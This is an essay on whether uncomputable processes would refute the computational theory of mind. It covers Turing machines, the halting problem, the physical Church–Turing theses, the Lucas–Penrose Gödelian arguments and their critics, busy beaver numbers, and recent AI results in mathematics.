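# Would uncomputable processes in physics or the brain refute the computational theory of mind?

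## Computable functions and three claims about the mind

The computational theory of mind, or computationalism, is a family of views in philosophy and cognitive science that treat thinking as a kind of computation. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts put forward the first version to use the modern mathematical notion of computation, in a theory of networks of idealised nerve cells. Later writers have often summarised the view as the claim that all mental processes are computable. A single process that no computer could reproduce, in the brain or in some part of nature that the brain uses, would seem to refute that claim. Critics have proposed several candidates, including mathematical insight, quantum randomness and the effects of quantum gravity. Whether any of these would refute computationalism depends on what "computable" means and on which claim about the mind a computationalist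 is making. The literature contains at least three such claims.

### Turing machines

The standard definition of computability comes from the English mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1936 described an idealised machine with a tape and a head. The tape is an endless row of squares, each blank or holding one symbol from a fixed finite alphabet. The head sits over one square at a time. At each step, a finite table of instructions determines, from the machine's internal state and the symbol under the head, what the head writes in that square, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state the machine enters next. When no instruction applies, the machine halts, and the contents of the tape are its output.

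In *Hypercomputation*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes a machine that tests whether a number is even. The number is written as a row of 1s, and the machine's two main states represent "even so far" and "odd so far". The head moves along the row, the machine switches between these states at each 1, and its state at the first blank square gives the answer.

A function is computable if some Turing machine gives its correct value for every input, and uncomputable otherwise. The machine can use any amount of time and memory, so a function counts as computable even if a single value would take longer to work out than the universe has existed. A real number, such as one-third or π, is computable if a Turing machine can write out its digits one after another without end. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can reproduce the behaviour of any other Turing machine from a coded description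 of it. An ordinary computer is a universal machine with limited memory, so "program" and "Turing machine" are interchangeable below.

Most functions on the whole numbers are uncomputable because there are more functions than programs. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so one can list all programs in order. Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that no such list can include every real number, and the same is true of functions on the whole numbers.

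### The halting problem

The best-known uncomputable function comes from the halting problem, the task of determining, for any given program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever.

Suppose a program H answers this question correctly in every case. A programmer could then use H to build a program Q, which takes the text of any program P as input. Q first runs H to find out whether P would halt when given its own text. If H answers yes, Q loops forever; if H answers no, Q halts. Now suppose Q is given its own text. If Q halts, H must have answered no, which is wrong. If Q loops forever, H must have answered yes, which is also wrong. Since the rest of Q is easy to write, H cannot exist.

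Textbooks usually credit this proof to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that neither the problem nor the proof appears there. Turing designed his machines to run forever, and he proved that no machine can decide whether an arbitrary machine will keep producing digits without end, which is a related but harder problem. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the halting problem in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it is fair to give Turing qualified credit, because he created the whole framework.

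The theorem shows that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it halts, but it does not make the answer unknowable for any particular program. That answer is either "yes" or "no", so one of two trivial programs prints it correctly, though it may be difficult to know which one.

Half of the halting problem is easy, because we can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops. But running a program can never confirm that it doesn't halt, because a program that is still going after a year might stop the next day. For example, a program could search for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem, that is, positive whole numbers with xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ and n greater than 2, and halt if it found one. Before the 1990s, someone could have run this program for decades without learning whether it would ever stop. We now know from Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem that it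 never will.

Logicians call such a problem semi-computable because some program gives the right answer whenever the answer is "halts" and gives no answer otherwise. Another program can start by printing "does not halt" and change this to "halts" if the program under study stops. It changes its answer at most once, and its last answer is always correct, but a person watching the output can never be sure that "does not halt" is the last answer.

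Ord describes how a little extra information would settle which programs in a finite set halt. Suppose someone reveals only how many of 1,000 programs halt. One can then run them all side by side until that many have stopped, and the rest never will. The revealed number takes ten binary digits to write down, while the full list of answers takes a thousand. A halting oracle, a hypothetical device that correctly answers every instance of the halting problem, would make this hint unnecessary. It is the standard example of a hypercomputer, a hypothetical device that computes an uncomputable function.

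### What the Church–Turing thesis is about

In 1936 a computer was a person whose job was to calculate. Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church both wanted to know what such a person could calculate by following rules, and they independently arrived at definitions that cover the same functions. Logicians call the kind of method they had in mind "effective". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), an effective method consists of a finite number of exact instructions, it reaches its result in a finite number of steps, and a person could in principle carry it out with only paper and pencil and without insight or ingenuity. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute every function that a person can calculate by an effective method.

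The case for the Church–Turing thesis is good. Several definitions of computability that look quite different turned out to be equivalent, and no one has found a counterexample to the thesis. In Turing's analysis, a human clerk takes in a limited number of symbols at a time, alters one symbol at a time and has a limited number of distinguishable states of mind, so a Turing machine can imitate every step of the clerk's work. Most logicians accept the thesis, though Turing himself thought it couldn't be proved mathematically. He wrote that propaganda was "more appropriate" than proof to a closely related claim.

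These considerations all concern clerks, and a machine need not share a clerk's limits. The encyclopedia describes an accelerating Turing machine, which takes one moment for its first step, half a moment for its second, a quarter for its third and so on, completing infinitely many steps within two moments. To decide whether a program halts, such a machine could print "does not halt", simulate the program, and correct the answer if the simulation stopped. After two moments the answer would be right. No clerk could work this way, so the example does not contradict the Church–Turing thesis. Whether anything in nature could is a question for physics.

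### The physical versions

Physicists and philosophers have since named claims about physical systems after Church and Turing. The physical Church–Turing thesis is the claim that physical systems generate only computable functions, or that people can use them to compute only such functions. Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, distinguishes a modest version from a bold one and defends the modest version. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, add a still stronger, super-bold version.

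| Version | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | Every function that a physical computing system computes is Turing-computable | A physical computer for an uncomputable function |
| Bold | A universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen accuracy | A physical process of any kind that no program can follow to the chosen accuracy |
| Super-bold | Every physical aspect of the behaviour of every physical system is Turing-computable | A general question about physical systems that no program answers correctly in all cases |

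The super-bold thesis entails the bold one, which entails the modest one. How far the bold thesis goes beyond the modest one depends on which systems compute. Itamar Pitowsky, a philosopher of physics, was willing to treat the orbiting planets as computing, so for him the two theses coincide. Piccinini holds that planets do not compute, so an uncomputable planetary motion would refute the bold thesis but not the modest one.

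A Turing machine illustrates the gap between bold and super-bold. Another Turing machine can imitate each movement of its head, so its behaviour is computable step by step, but no program can determine for every Turing machine whether it will ever halt. Physicists also ask questions about all future time rather than a particular moment. Pitowsky's examples are whether the solar system is stable and whether a given motion is periodic. Even if a program could predict the position of every planet on any date, there might be no general method for answering such questions.

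The phrase "to any chosen accuracy" avoids a problem with requiring perfect simulation. The physicist David Deutsch, who proposed a similar principle in 1985, required perfect simulation and saw that a Turing machine could not achieve it for the continuous systems of classical physics, because their states vary smoothly and a Turing machine works in discrete symbols. For related reasons, Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, doubts that anyone can state a bold thesis that is both precise and true, and adds that any genuinely random process would refute it. Copeland and Shagrir answer the worry about continuity by requiring only approximation. Approximation is what matters for the mind, since nobody expects two performances by the same brain to match exactly.

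The physical theses concern what can be computed at all, not how fast. A quantum computer might factor large numbers far faster than any ordinary machine and still compute nothing that a Turing machine could not compute eventually. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) assigns a separate thesis to each physical theory, and some may be true while others are false. In *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Copeland and Shagrir (2019) know of no evidence against even the super-bold version for the actual universe, but they think it premature to assert it. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) also treats all the forms as open, and raises the question of whether anyone could ever confirm that a system exceeds a Turing machine.

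### Processes that occur and processes that people can use

Even if an uncomputable process existed, people might not be able to compute anything with it. Ord calls a process mathematically harnessable if its behaviour is deterministic, or close enough that one can make the chance of error as small as one likes, and if it has a finite mathematical definition that people could come to know through science. In other words, someone could use the process to get correct answers to a question chosen in advance.

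Ord imagines a universe that permits measurements of unlimited precision and contains a rod of some mineral whose length is an uncomputable number. Anyone who measures the rod more and more precisely gets a string of digits that no Turing machine could produce, so an uncomputable process is taking place. But if nobody can learn anything else about the number, its digits don't answer any question, and the people measuring the rod may be unable even to prove that the number is uncomputable. If the best physics of that universe also implies that all natural rods of this mineral have the same length, measuring one rod predicts the length of the others, which no computer could do. Ord calls this case physically harnessable, though it is still useless for mathematics. If people also knew that the nth digit recorded whether the nth program halts, the rod would be a halting oracle.

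A universe might be full of uncomputable processes and still give its inhabitants no more computing power than a Turing machine has. Ord regards this as the worst outcome for physics, because no one could then build a machine that simulates every physical situation.

Piccinini similarly counts a physical process as a computation only if a finite observer can use it to get the values of a function. The observer must be able to build the system, start it, repeat the process and read the result, and must be able to define the function independently of the process. Schmitz (2023), in *On Epistemically Useful Physical Computation*, accepts the motive for this requirement but argues that the part about building is circular. To know which processes can serve in a computer, we need to know which computers people can build, and to know that, we already need to know which processes people can control.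 Schmitz thinks Piccinini escapes the circle by tacitly assuming that building procedures are Turing-computable. Schmitz calls this assumption a good default, but one that may make the modest thesis look safer than it is.

The requirement that the result be readable is less troublesome. A thrown ball may well travel an uncomputable number of metres, since almost all real numbers are uncomputable, but nobody can measure the distance exactly. Such quantities may be everywhere, but they cast no doubt on any claim about what people or brains can do.

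### Three claims about the mind

The sentence "all mental processes are computable" can express any of three claims, and an uncomputable process would have different implications for each.

The computability thesis is that a Turing machine could reproduce every mental process, apart from chance variation. Piccinini's version for the brain, which he labels (C), is that the functions from neural inputs to neural outputs are Turing-computable. (C) leaves open how the brain gets from the inputs to the outputs.

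The explanatory thesis is that computations the brain performs explain mental capacities. Piccinini calls this computationalism and treats it as an empirical hypothesis that neuroscience will have to settle. The sufficiency thesis is that carrying out the right computation is enough for having a mind. Chalmers (2012) defends versions of both theses in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, and takes them to be the foundations of artificial intelligence and cognitive science.

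The weather shows how the computability thesis could be true and the explanatory thesis false. Meteorologists simulate storms on computers, and for all anyone knows a large enough computer could simulate a storm to any accuracy. If so, the weather is computable in the sense of the bold thesis. Yet meteorologists explain storms by heat, pressure and moisture, without claiming that the air computes. Similarly, a brain's outputs might be a computable function of its inputs because its chemistry is computable, while the right account of memory or perception made no use of computation. Piccinini uses the example of stomachs, which are mechanisms but do not compute.

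On Chalmers's account, a physical system carries out a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure, so every system, even a digesting stomach, carries out some computation. But that computation isn't what makes the process digestion, because different materials with the same causal pattern would not break down food. Chalmers argues that minds are different because most mental properties depend only on the pattern of causes and effects among the parts, so replacing neurons one by one with equivalent silicon chips would preserve them. If he is right, a sufficiently detailed computer model of a mind is a mind, even though a computer model of a storm is not a storm.

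John Searle, a well-known opponent of this last idea, readily accepts the computability thesis. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), he holds that a computer could simulate a brain in the same sense in which it could simulate weather systems or the New York stock market, but denies that running a program could ever amount to having a mind. So one of computationalism's best-known defenders and one of its best-known critics both accept the computability thesis.

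An uncomputable process in the brain would directly contradict (C) if it affected what the brain does. The explanatory thesis could still hold if, as the philosopher Jack Copeland proposes, "computation" covers more than Turing machines can do. The sufficiency thesis is harder to refute, because human minds could depend on something uncomputable while some other system had a mind purely by running a program. But such a process would weaken Chalmers's argument for the sufficiency thesis, which assumes that a computation can capture the causal pattern in the human brain.

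### The Church–Turing fallacy

Many writers have committed what Copeland calls the Church–Turing fallacy, the mistake of thinking that the computability thesis needs no evidence from brains because Church and Turing had already established it. Perhaps the earliest example, according to Piccinini, is the mathematician John von Neumann's 1951 claim that McCulloch and Pitts's results show that a finite neural network can produce any behaviour that one can describe completely and unambiguously. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote in Scientific American in 1990 that a standard digital computer, given the right program and enough memory and time, can compute any rule-governed function from inputs to outputs. The halting function is a counterexample, because its rule is definite (1 if the program halts, 0 if it does not) but no digital computer computes it.

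Searle likewise claims that it follows trivially from the Church–Turing thesis that computers can simulate the brain, because they can simulate anything that can be described precisely enough as a set of steps. But the thesis applies to steps that a clerk could carry out by rote. Applying it to the brain requires first showing that the brain's activity amounts to steps of that sort, which is most of what was in dispute.

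There are better arguments of this kind, but each needs a further premise. If the brain follows an effective procedure, then by the Church–Turing thesis what it computes is Turing-computable. If the brain is a computing system and the modest physical thesis is true, then the brain is not a hypercomputer. The bold thesis implies (C) with no premise about the brain except that it is physical. Piccinini calls this a Pyrrhic victory, because the same reasoning applies to the weather and the liver, so we learn nothing about minds in particular. His objection is fair if the aim is to support the explanatory thesis, but it doesn't undermine the argument for the computability thesis.

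Daniel Dennett offered a different argument. A good psychological theory of intelligence must not contain parts whose own intelligence is unexplained, so its smallest parts must do jobs that need no intelligence. Dennett concluded that those jobs must fall under Church's thesis. Piccinini accepts this for theories that consist of procedures, but points out that a theory can also explain a capacity by describing a mechanism, such as a stomach, whose parts follow no procedure. A part of such a mechanism can need no intelligence and still do something that cannot be computed by rote.

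The strongest case for the computability thesis, which Chalmers makes, starts from physics instead. As far as we can tell, the basic laws of physics are computable, so a computer could simulate the physical processes in each neuron, and therefore the whole brain. This argument avoids the fallacy because its premise is about the laws of nature. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) objects that nobody could ever obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions for a system as complex as a brain. That may be so, and it would matter greatly to anyone trying to build such a simulation, but the computability thesis requires only that a suitable program exists, whether or not anyone could find it.

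Because the argument rests on physics, new discoveries could overturn it, and Chalmers describes three that would. The fundamental laws might be uncomputable in a way that affects thinking. Our abilities might depend on the infinitely precise value of some continuous quantity, or on a non-physical substance whose workings are not computable. Chalmers thought all three unlikely.

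## The view that human reasoning does something no computer can

Some philosophers and mathematicians think that mathematicians already do something no Turing machine could do, so there is no need to wait for discoveries in physics. The British philosopher John Lucas argued for this in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose based two books on the argument, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Chalmers starts from computable physics and concludes that thought is computable, whereas Penrose starts from his view that thought is uncomputable and concludes that physics must contain an uncomputable process for the brain to use. Both Lucas and Penrose rely on a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel.

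### Gödel's theorems

A formal system consists of a language, axioms, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones, all exact enough that a program can check whether a sequence of sentences is a proof. Peano arithmetic is the standard example for the whole numbers. Every formal system corresponds to a program that prints its theorems one after another, and vice versa. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent system is useless because every sentence follows from a contradiction.

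In 1931 Gödel found a way to assign numbers to sentences and proofs, so that "this sequence proves that sentence" becomes a claim about numbers. For any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, he could then write an arithmetical sentence G(F) that is true exactly when F contains no proof of it. If F proved G(F), it could also prove that such a proof exists, which contradicts G(F), so F would be inconsistent. If F is consistent, then, G(F) is a truth of arithmetic that F cannot prove.

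F can carry out most of this reasoning itself. It can prove that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G(F), which is impossible if F is consistent. Gödel concluded that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency.

A program could run through all of F's proofs and stop if it finds a contradiction. F is consistent if and only if this program never halts. Running the program could never confirm that, but a stronger system can sometimes prove it. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner 2018) describes how second-order arithmetic proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, third-order arithmetic proves that second-order arithmetic is consistent, and so on upwards, though none of these systems can prove its own consistency.

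### Lucas's argument

*Minds, Machines and Goedel* (Lucas 1961) argues that no machine is an adequate model of a person's mind. A machine has finitely many parts, and so finitely many starting assumptions and types of operation. We could write these down as the axioms and rules of a formal system, and whatever the machine can produce as true would be a theorem of that system. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, the system has a Gödel sentence that the machine cannot produce. But a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.

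Lucas accepted that an engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine, but he replied that the improved machine would have a Gödel sentence of its own. Even a routine that added Gödel sentences without end would have to follow a finite rule, so the result would still be a formal system with a Gödel sentence it could not prove. Turing had objected in 1950 that a person can outdo only one machine at a time. Lucas thought this was enough, since anyone who believes the mind is a machine believes it is some particular machine. He compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist puts forward a definite machine and Lucas finds something it cannot do.

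The argument's weak point is its assumption that the machine is consistent. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that G(F) is true if F is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To do better than the machine, Lucas has to know that it is consistent. He saw this difficulty and answered that a machine that models him must be consistent because he is. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had suggested to him that people are inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that people do contradict themselves but withdraw one of the claims when they notice, whereas an inconsistent system would assert anything. He thought it reasonable for a mind to assert its own consistency on informal grounds.

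Even if he is right about that, people who are sure of their own consistency learn nothing from this about a long computer program until they know that the program describes them. A person might instead try to judge the consistency of any program from its text, and Koellner gives an example of what this would take. Suppose the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, is added to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. The resulting system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, so for more than 150 years nobody knew whether this short list of axioms was consistent, until a proof produced with AI settled the hypothesis in November 2026. Someone who could tell whether every formal system is consistent could also tell whether every program halts. Assuming from the start that people have this ability therefore means assuming that they are halting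 oracles, which is more than Lucas set out to prove.

### Which machine?

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, a paper that first appeared in 1967, rebuilt the argument in twenty steps to find out exactly what it needs. In outline, take a mathematician, Ada, and let her output be everything she can prove plus whatever follows from it by logic. She can only prove truths, so her output is consistent, and she can prove this by the reasoning just given. Now suppose that there is a program W such that:

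- Ada can prove that W includes basic arithmetic;
- Ada can prove that W prints only sentences in her output;
- W prints every sentence in her output.

Since Ada can prove that W prints only what is in her output, she can prove that W is consistent. W prints everything in her output, so W also proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, W is then inconsistent, and so is Ada. So no program satisfies all three conditions.

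Lucas concludes that no program prints everything Ada can prove. But such a program may exist, and Ada may be unable to prove the other two things about it. As Benacerraf pointed out, she may be a Turing machine with a program too complicated for her to work out.

The same possibility undermines Lucas's game. Lucas may be able to fault every machine that the mechanist can describe, but the mechanist is human, and humans may be able to describe only fairly simple machines. Lucas could therefore win every round and still be a machine too complex for any human to describe. He would also need to see each machine's program, because he could not construct the Gödel sentence of a sealed box that printed theorems.

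Ada lacks proof that she is a particular machine. Shapiro (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, points out that a suitably idealised person could have very good inductive evidence of this, for example from neuroscience, without being able to prove it with mathematical certainty.

### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel had drawn a more careful conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He argued that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are problems about whole numbers that no human proof could ever settle, and he allowed that both might be the case. The argument assumes that every sentence human mathematicians could prove with unlimited time, memory and attention is true. If some program prints exactly these sentences, then by Gödel's theorem it misses some truth about whole numbers. No human could prove that truth, and no human could disprove it either,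 since humans prove only truths.

Lucas asserts the first alternative outright, while Gödel claimed only that at least one of the two holds. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that human reason can settle every mathematical question, but he did not think he had proved it. He expected a proof once logicians had resolved the paradoxes that arise when concepts such as truth apply to themselves.

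The second alternative may not be so hard to accept. It would mean, for instance, that some program runs forever although no human proof could establish that it does. Penrose recalls that before he heard the details of Gödel's theorem as a graduate student, he was disturbed by the thought that some mathematical truths might be inaccessible to human reason. Many mathematicians share the feeling, but it reflects a hope that human reason can reach every mathematical truth, and Gödel's theorem does not support that hope.

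Koellner made explicit assumptions about an ideal mathematician. She knows only truths, knows every truth of elementary logic, draws every consequence of what she knows by basic inference, and, whenever she knows something, knows that she knows it. These assumptions are generous, since some truths of logic contain more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. They suffice to prove Gödel's disjunction, and theorems by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson determine how much more can be proved from them.

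| Claim | Status under these assumptions |
|---|---|
| Some Turing machine proves exactly what the ideal mathematician proves | No contradiction follows (Reinhardt) |
| The ideal mathematician knows that some Turing machine does so | No contradiction follows (Carlson) |
| There is a particular Turing machine that the ideal mathematician knows to do so | Contradictory (Reinhardt) |

The ideal mathematician could know that she is a Turing machine as long as she does not know which one. Koellner thinks that Lucas and Penrose may have confused the claim that she knows which machine she is with the claim that she is a machine at all. Ruling out that she is a machine requires further assumptions.

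### Penrose's argument from the halting problem

Looking back at his 1961 paper, Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, grants that Turing's theorem is easier to prove than Gödel's and applies more directly to machines. Penrose used a Turing-style argument in *Shadows of the Mind*. McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*, sets it out as follows.

Suppose that a program A contains every method mathematicians have for establishing that a computation never stops. Given two numbers, q and n, A halts only if program number q runs forever on input n. When both numbers are n, the computation A(n, n) depends on a single number, so it matches some program k in the list of all programs that take one number as input. Running program k on its own number is therefore the same computation as A(k, k), which is also the computation that A(k, k) is supposed to assess. If it halted, A would be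 wrongly certifying that it runs forever. So if A makes no mistakes, the computation runs forever and A never reports this. But we have just worked out that it runs forever, so A does not contain all our methods.

Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not find out mathematical truths by using a "knowably sound" algorithm, where "sound" means that it never certifies a falsehood. Replying to nine commentaries on the book in the journal *Psyche*, Penrose (1996) noted that none of them had disputed this conclusion. McDermott, a computer scientist, calls it correct but harmless. It rules out only algorithms that we can know to be sound. We could see that A(k, k) runs forever only because we were entitled to assume that A is sound, and a computer with the same assumption among its axioms would reach the same result. Given just the text of an unfamiliar program, neither a person nor a computer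 has a general method for telling whether it is sound. A defender of the computability thesis can therefore reply that the algorithm in our heads might be unsound, or that it might be sound without our being able to know it.

McDermott takes the first way. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody pointed out its mistake in print for eleven years. McDermott doubts that the claims mathematicians accept have ever been free of contradiction. Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct such errors, and that his argument concerns what they could see in principle. But this shifts the argument from actual mathematicians to an ideal, and even if the ideal is uncomputable, it doesn't follow that the people who imperfectly pursue it are. Penrose concedes that this gap between ideal and practice may seem reasonable, but asks how a mere computer could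 strive towards an uncomputable standard at all. One answer is that a program can detect and fix many errors without having a method that catches every one.

Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, grants that our reasoning is sound in principle but denies that we could see this by examining the algorithm behind it. Penrose had argued that we could, because we would recognise each of its axioms as true and each of its rules as valid. Chalmers objects that a simulation of a whole brain would look nothing like a list of axioms and rules. One could translate it into that form, but the translated rules might be as hard to understand as the brain itself.

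Penrose finds such an unfathomable algorithm possible but far-fetched, because it would have to deal correctly with questions that go beyond the standard axioms of set theory. Such questions played no part in the lives of our remote ancestors. He thinks natural selection must have favoured a general and uncomputable capacity for understanding. Selection may plausibly have favoured a general capacity, but a general capacity can also be computable. A program could follow the rule "when you accept a system, also accept that it is consistent", which would take it beyond the standard axioms. Penrose's stronger cases come from repeating this step through longer and longer infinite sequences of systems, and it is far from obvious that human mathematicians can continue that process without limit.

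### The new argument in *Shadows of the Mind*

Later in the book, Penrose gives an argument that avoids both objections. Chalmers thought that it was much better than the earlier arguments and that most commentators had missed it. Ada does not have to know that she is a particular machine, or to examine the machine and find it sound. She only supposes that she is that machine and works out what follows.

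1. Suppose that the system F captures every method of proof available to Ada. For short, she supposes "I am F".
2. She trusts her own methods of proof. So on this supposition F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. On the same supposition the extra axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
4. A sound system is consistent. So if Ada is F, the Gödel sentence G(F′) is true and F′ cannot prove it.
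5. But Ada has just proved "if I am F, then G(F′) is true". If she is F, then F can prove this conditional as well.
6. F′ has the axiom "I am F", so it can combine the two and prove G(F′). This contradicts step 4.

Ada is therefore not F, and since F could have been any formal system, she is not any machine.

Chalmers found no obvious error in this but came to doubt the self-trust in step 2. Following a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, he showed that self-trust leads to contradiction even without the assumption that a program could reproduce Ada's thinking. Consider the sentence "Ada does not believe this sentence", where believing means accepting with complete mathematical certainty. If she believed it, she would also believe that she believed it, and she could deduce from the sentence that she did not, which would make her beliefs contradictory. Therefore, if her beliefs are consistent,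 she does not believe the sentence, and it is true. Ada can follow this reasoning, so if she is certain that her beliefs are consistent, she becomes certain of the sentence and contradicts herself. Chalmers concludes that Penrose has blamed the wrong premise, because even if we are sound, we cannot be certain of it in the way that step 2 requires.

Penrose responded that self-trust is safe if it covers only claims that a given program never halts. He imagined a believer that asserts exactly the true claims of this kind, which would take a halting oracle. It can privately reflect that all its assertions are true without creating a paradox, because "I do not believe this sentence" is not a claim it is allowed to assert. Penrose compared this with set theory, where mathematicians reason safely about many collections but fall into contradiction with the set of all sets.

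This is a good reply to the claim that self-trust is always contradictory, but the restriction also disables his own argument. In step 5, F has to prove "if I am F, then G(F′) is true". That conditional is partly about Ada, so it is not just a claim that some program never halts. If F's theorems include only claims about halting, then F need not prove the conditional, and F′ has nothing to combine with its extra axiom. Stern's *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox* makes a similar point. It shows that the unrestricted argument requires that whatever an ideal mathematician can prove is true, and that the ideal mathematician can prove whatever we establish along the way. John Myhill and Richard Montague proved in the 1960s that these two assumptions are contradictory together, though each sounds harmless. Shapiro's *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument* also finds that the premises appear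 inconsistent unless restricted, and that the usual restrictions either invalidate Penrose's reasoning or bring in further presuppositions.

Gödel hoped that a proper treatment of such paradoxes would lead to a proof that the mind is not a machine. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, tested this with a system called DTK, in which truth and provability can apply to sentences about themselves without contradiction. In DTK, Gödel's disjunction is provable, Penrose's new argument is invalid, and neither half of the disjunction can be proved or refuted. Strengthening the assumptions about provability makes no difference. Koellner gives reasons to expect the same result from any plausible theory of truth, though he could not check every one.

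Stern found a consistent theory that proves the mind is not a machine. The proof uses the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true". In that theory neither the liar sentence nor its negation counts as true, so the sentence "either the liar sentence holds or it does not" is not true either. But every system with ordinary logic proves that sentence, so a mind that proves only truths differs from every such system. Stern rejects this as a serious argument about minds because it depends entirely on how one particular theory handles a paradox.

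Some defenders are encouraged by the critics' disagreement. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) cites the philosopher John Burgess's remark that logicians do not all agree about where exactly the fallacy lies. They do disagree, but much of the disagreement is over which of several doubtful premises to reject, and a defender needs all of them to be true. The results of Reinhardt and Koellner indicate that accepting the coherent premises still leaves the question open.

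### Busy beaver numbers

In *A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds based on the busy beaver problem* (2006), the cognitive scientist Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues tried another argument, based on the progress people have made on an uncomputable function.

The Hungarian-American mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the busy beaver problem in 1962. Take all Turing machines that have n states and use only two symbols, 0 and 1, where 0 also serves as the blank. Start each one on a blank tape. Some run forever, and the others eventually halt. The nth busy beaver number, BB(n), is the largest number of steps that any of the halting machines takes. (Radó also counted the largest number of 1s that a halting machine leaves on the tape, and Bringsjord and colleagues use this version.)

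| States | Most steps before halting | Most 1s left on the tape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 21 | 6 |
| 4 | 107 | 13 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 | 4,098 |

No program can compute BB(n) for every n. If one could, it would solve the halting problem for machines started on a blank tape, because an n-state machine that has not stopped after BB(n) steps never will. This special case is as hard as the general problem, since one can build any input into the machine. BB(n) also eventually outgrows every computable function.

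Around 1990, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps before halting. The proof that no other halting five-state machine runs longer was completed only in 2024. There are about 17 trillion five-state machines, though many are trivial variants of one another. An online group called the bbchallenge collaboration wrote programs that recognise various patterns of endless running, applied them to the machines left after removing these variants, and analysed the few unresolved cases individually. A contributor known as mxdys then produced a version of the whole proof that the proof-checking program Coq verified.

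The sixth number is far larger. In 2025 mxdys found a six-state machine that halts after more steps than a tower of powers 2^2^2^… whose height is the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. This gives only a lower bound, and the exact value was still unknown in 2025. One obstacle to finding it is a six-state machine called Antihydra, which starts from the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down. It halts if there are ever more than twice as many odd results as even ones. Odd and even results seem to occur about equally often, so it almost certainly runs forever, but nobody had proved it.

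Bringsjord and colleagues argue that if people can determine the busy beaver number for n states, they can eventually determine it for n + 1. Because the first few values are known, this would mean that people can determine every one. No Turing machine can do this, so Bringsjord and colleagues conclude that human minds are not Turing machines.

The argument is valid, but success with five small cases is poor evidence for its step from n to n + 1. A program that only searched for proofs from standard axioms would also find the first five values before eventually stalling, so success so far doesn't show that people will avoid a stall. In 2023 Johannes Riebel described a machine with 745 states that halts only if the standard axioms of set theory are inconsistent. If those axioms are consistent, they cannot settle BB(745), because its value could be used to check whether the machine halts and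 so to prove their consistency, which the axioms cannot do themselves. People would have to go beyond the axioms, and any new system they adopted would have the same limitation for machines with more states. Assuming that people will always find the right new axioms assumes the uncomputable ability in question.

People did invent new methods in the work on BB(5), but those methods were themselves programs, and computers applied them to nearly all the machines.

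### What AI mathematics bears on

Penrose (1990) opposed "strong AI", the view that the brain acts just as a computer does and that consciousness arises from carrying out computations. He guessed that no algorithmic computer could properly pass the Turing test, in which a questioner tries to tell a hidden computer from a hidden person, at least not in the foreseeable future. Six years later he wrote that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could converse as fluently as the robot mathematician in *Shadows of the Mind*. He had these doubts because he thought computers lack mathematical understanding.

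By the end of 2026, computers had done much mathematics that anyone would have credited to understanding if a person had done it. Besides the Riemann hypothesis, AI systems overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that a logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve. Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, reported that its model found the central idea with no human input. The LessWrong writer djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Only about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

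These systems run on ordinary computers, so a Turing machine could reproduce what they do, apart from chance variation. They are strong evidence against the premise that solving hard problems, or finding fruitful new ideas, requires something uncomputable. In 1996 Penrose argued that if a computer had a stored list of correct answers, those answers would come from the understanding of whoever compiled the list. He could similarly reply that AI systems' answers come from the human mathematics they learned from. That may explain where many of their techniques came from, but it cannot explain new proofs of results that no human had managed to prove, unless combining and extending learned techniques counts as computation, in which case much of human mathematics might be computation too.

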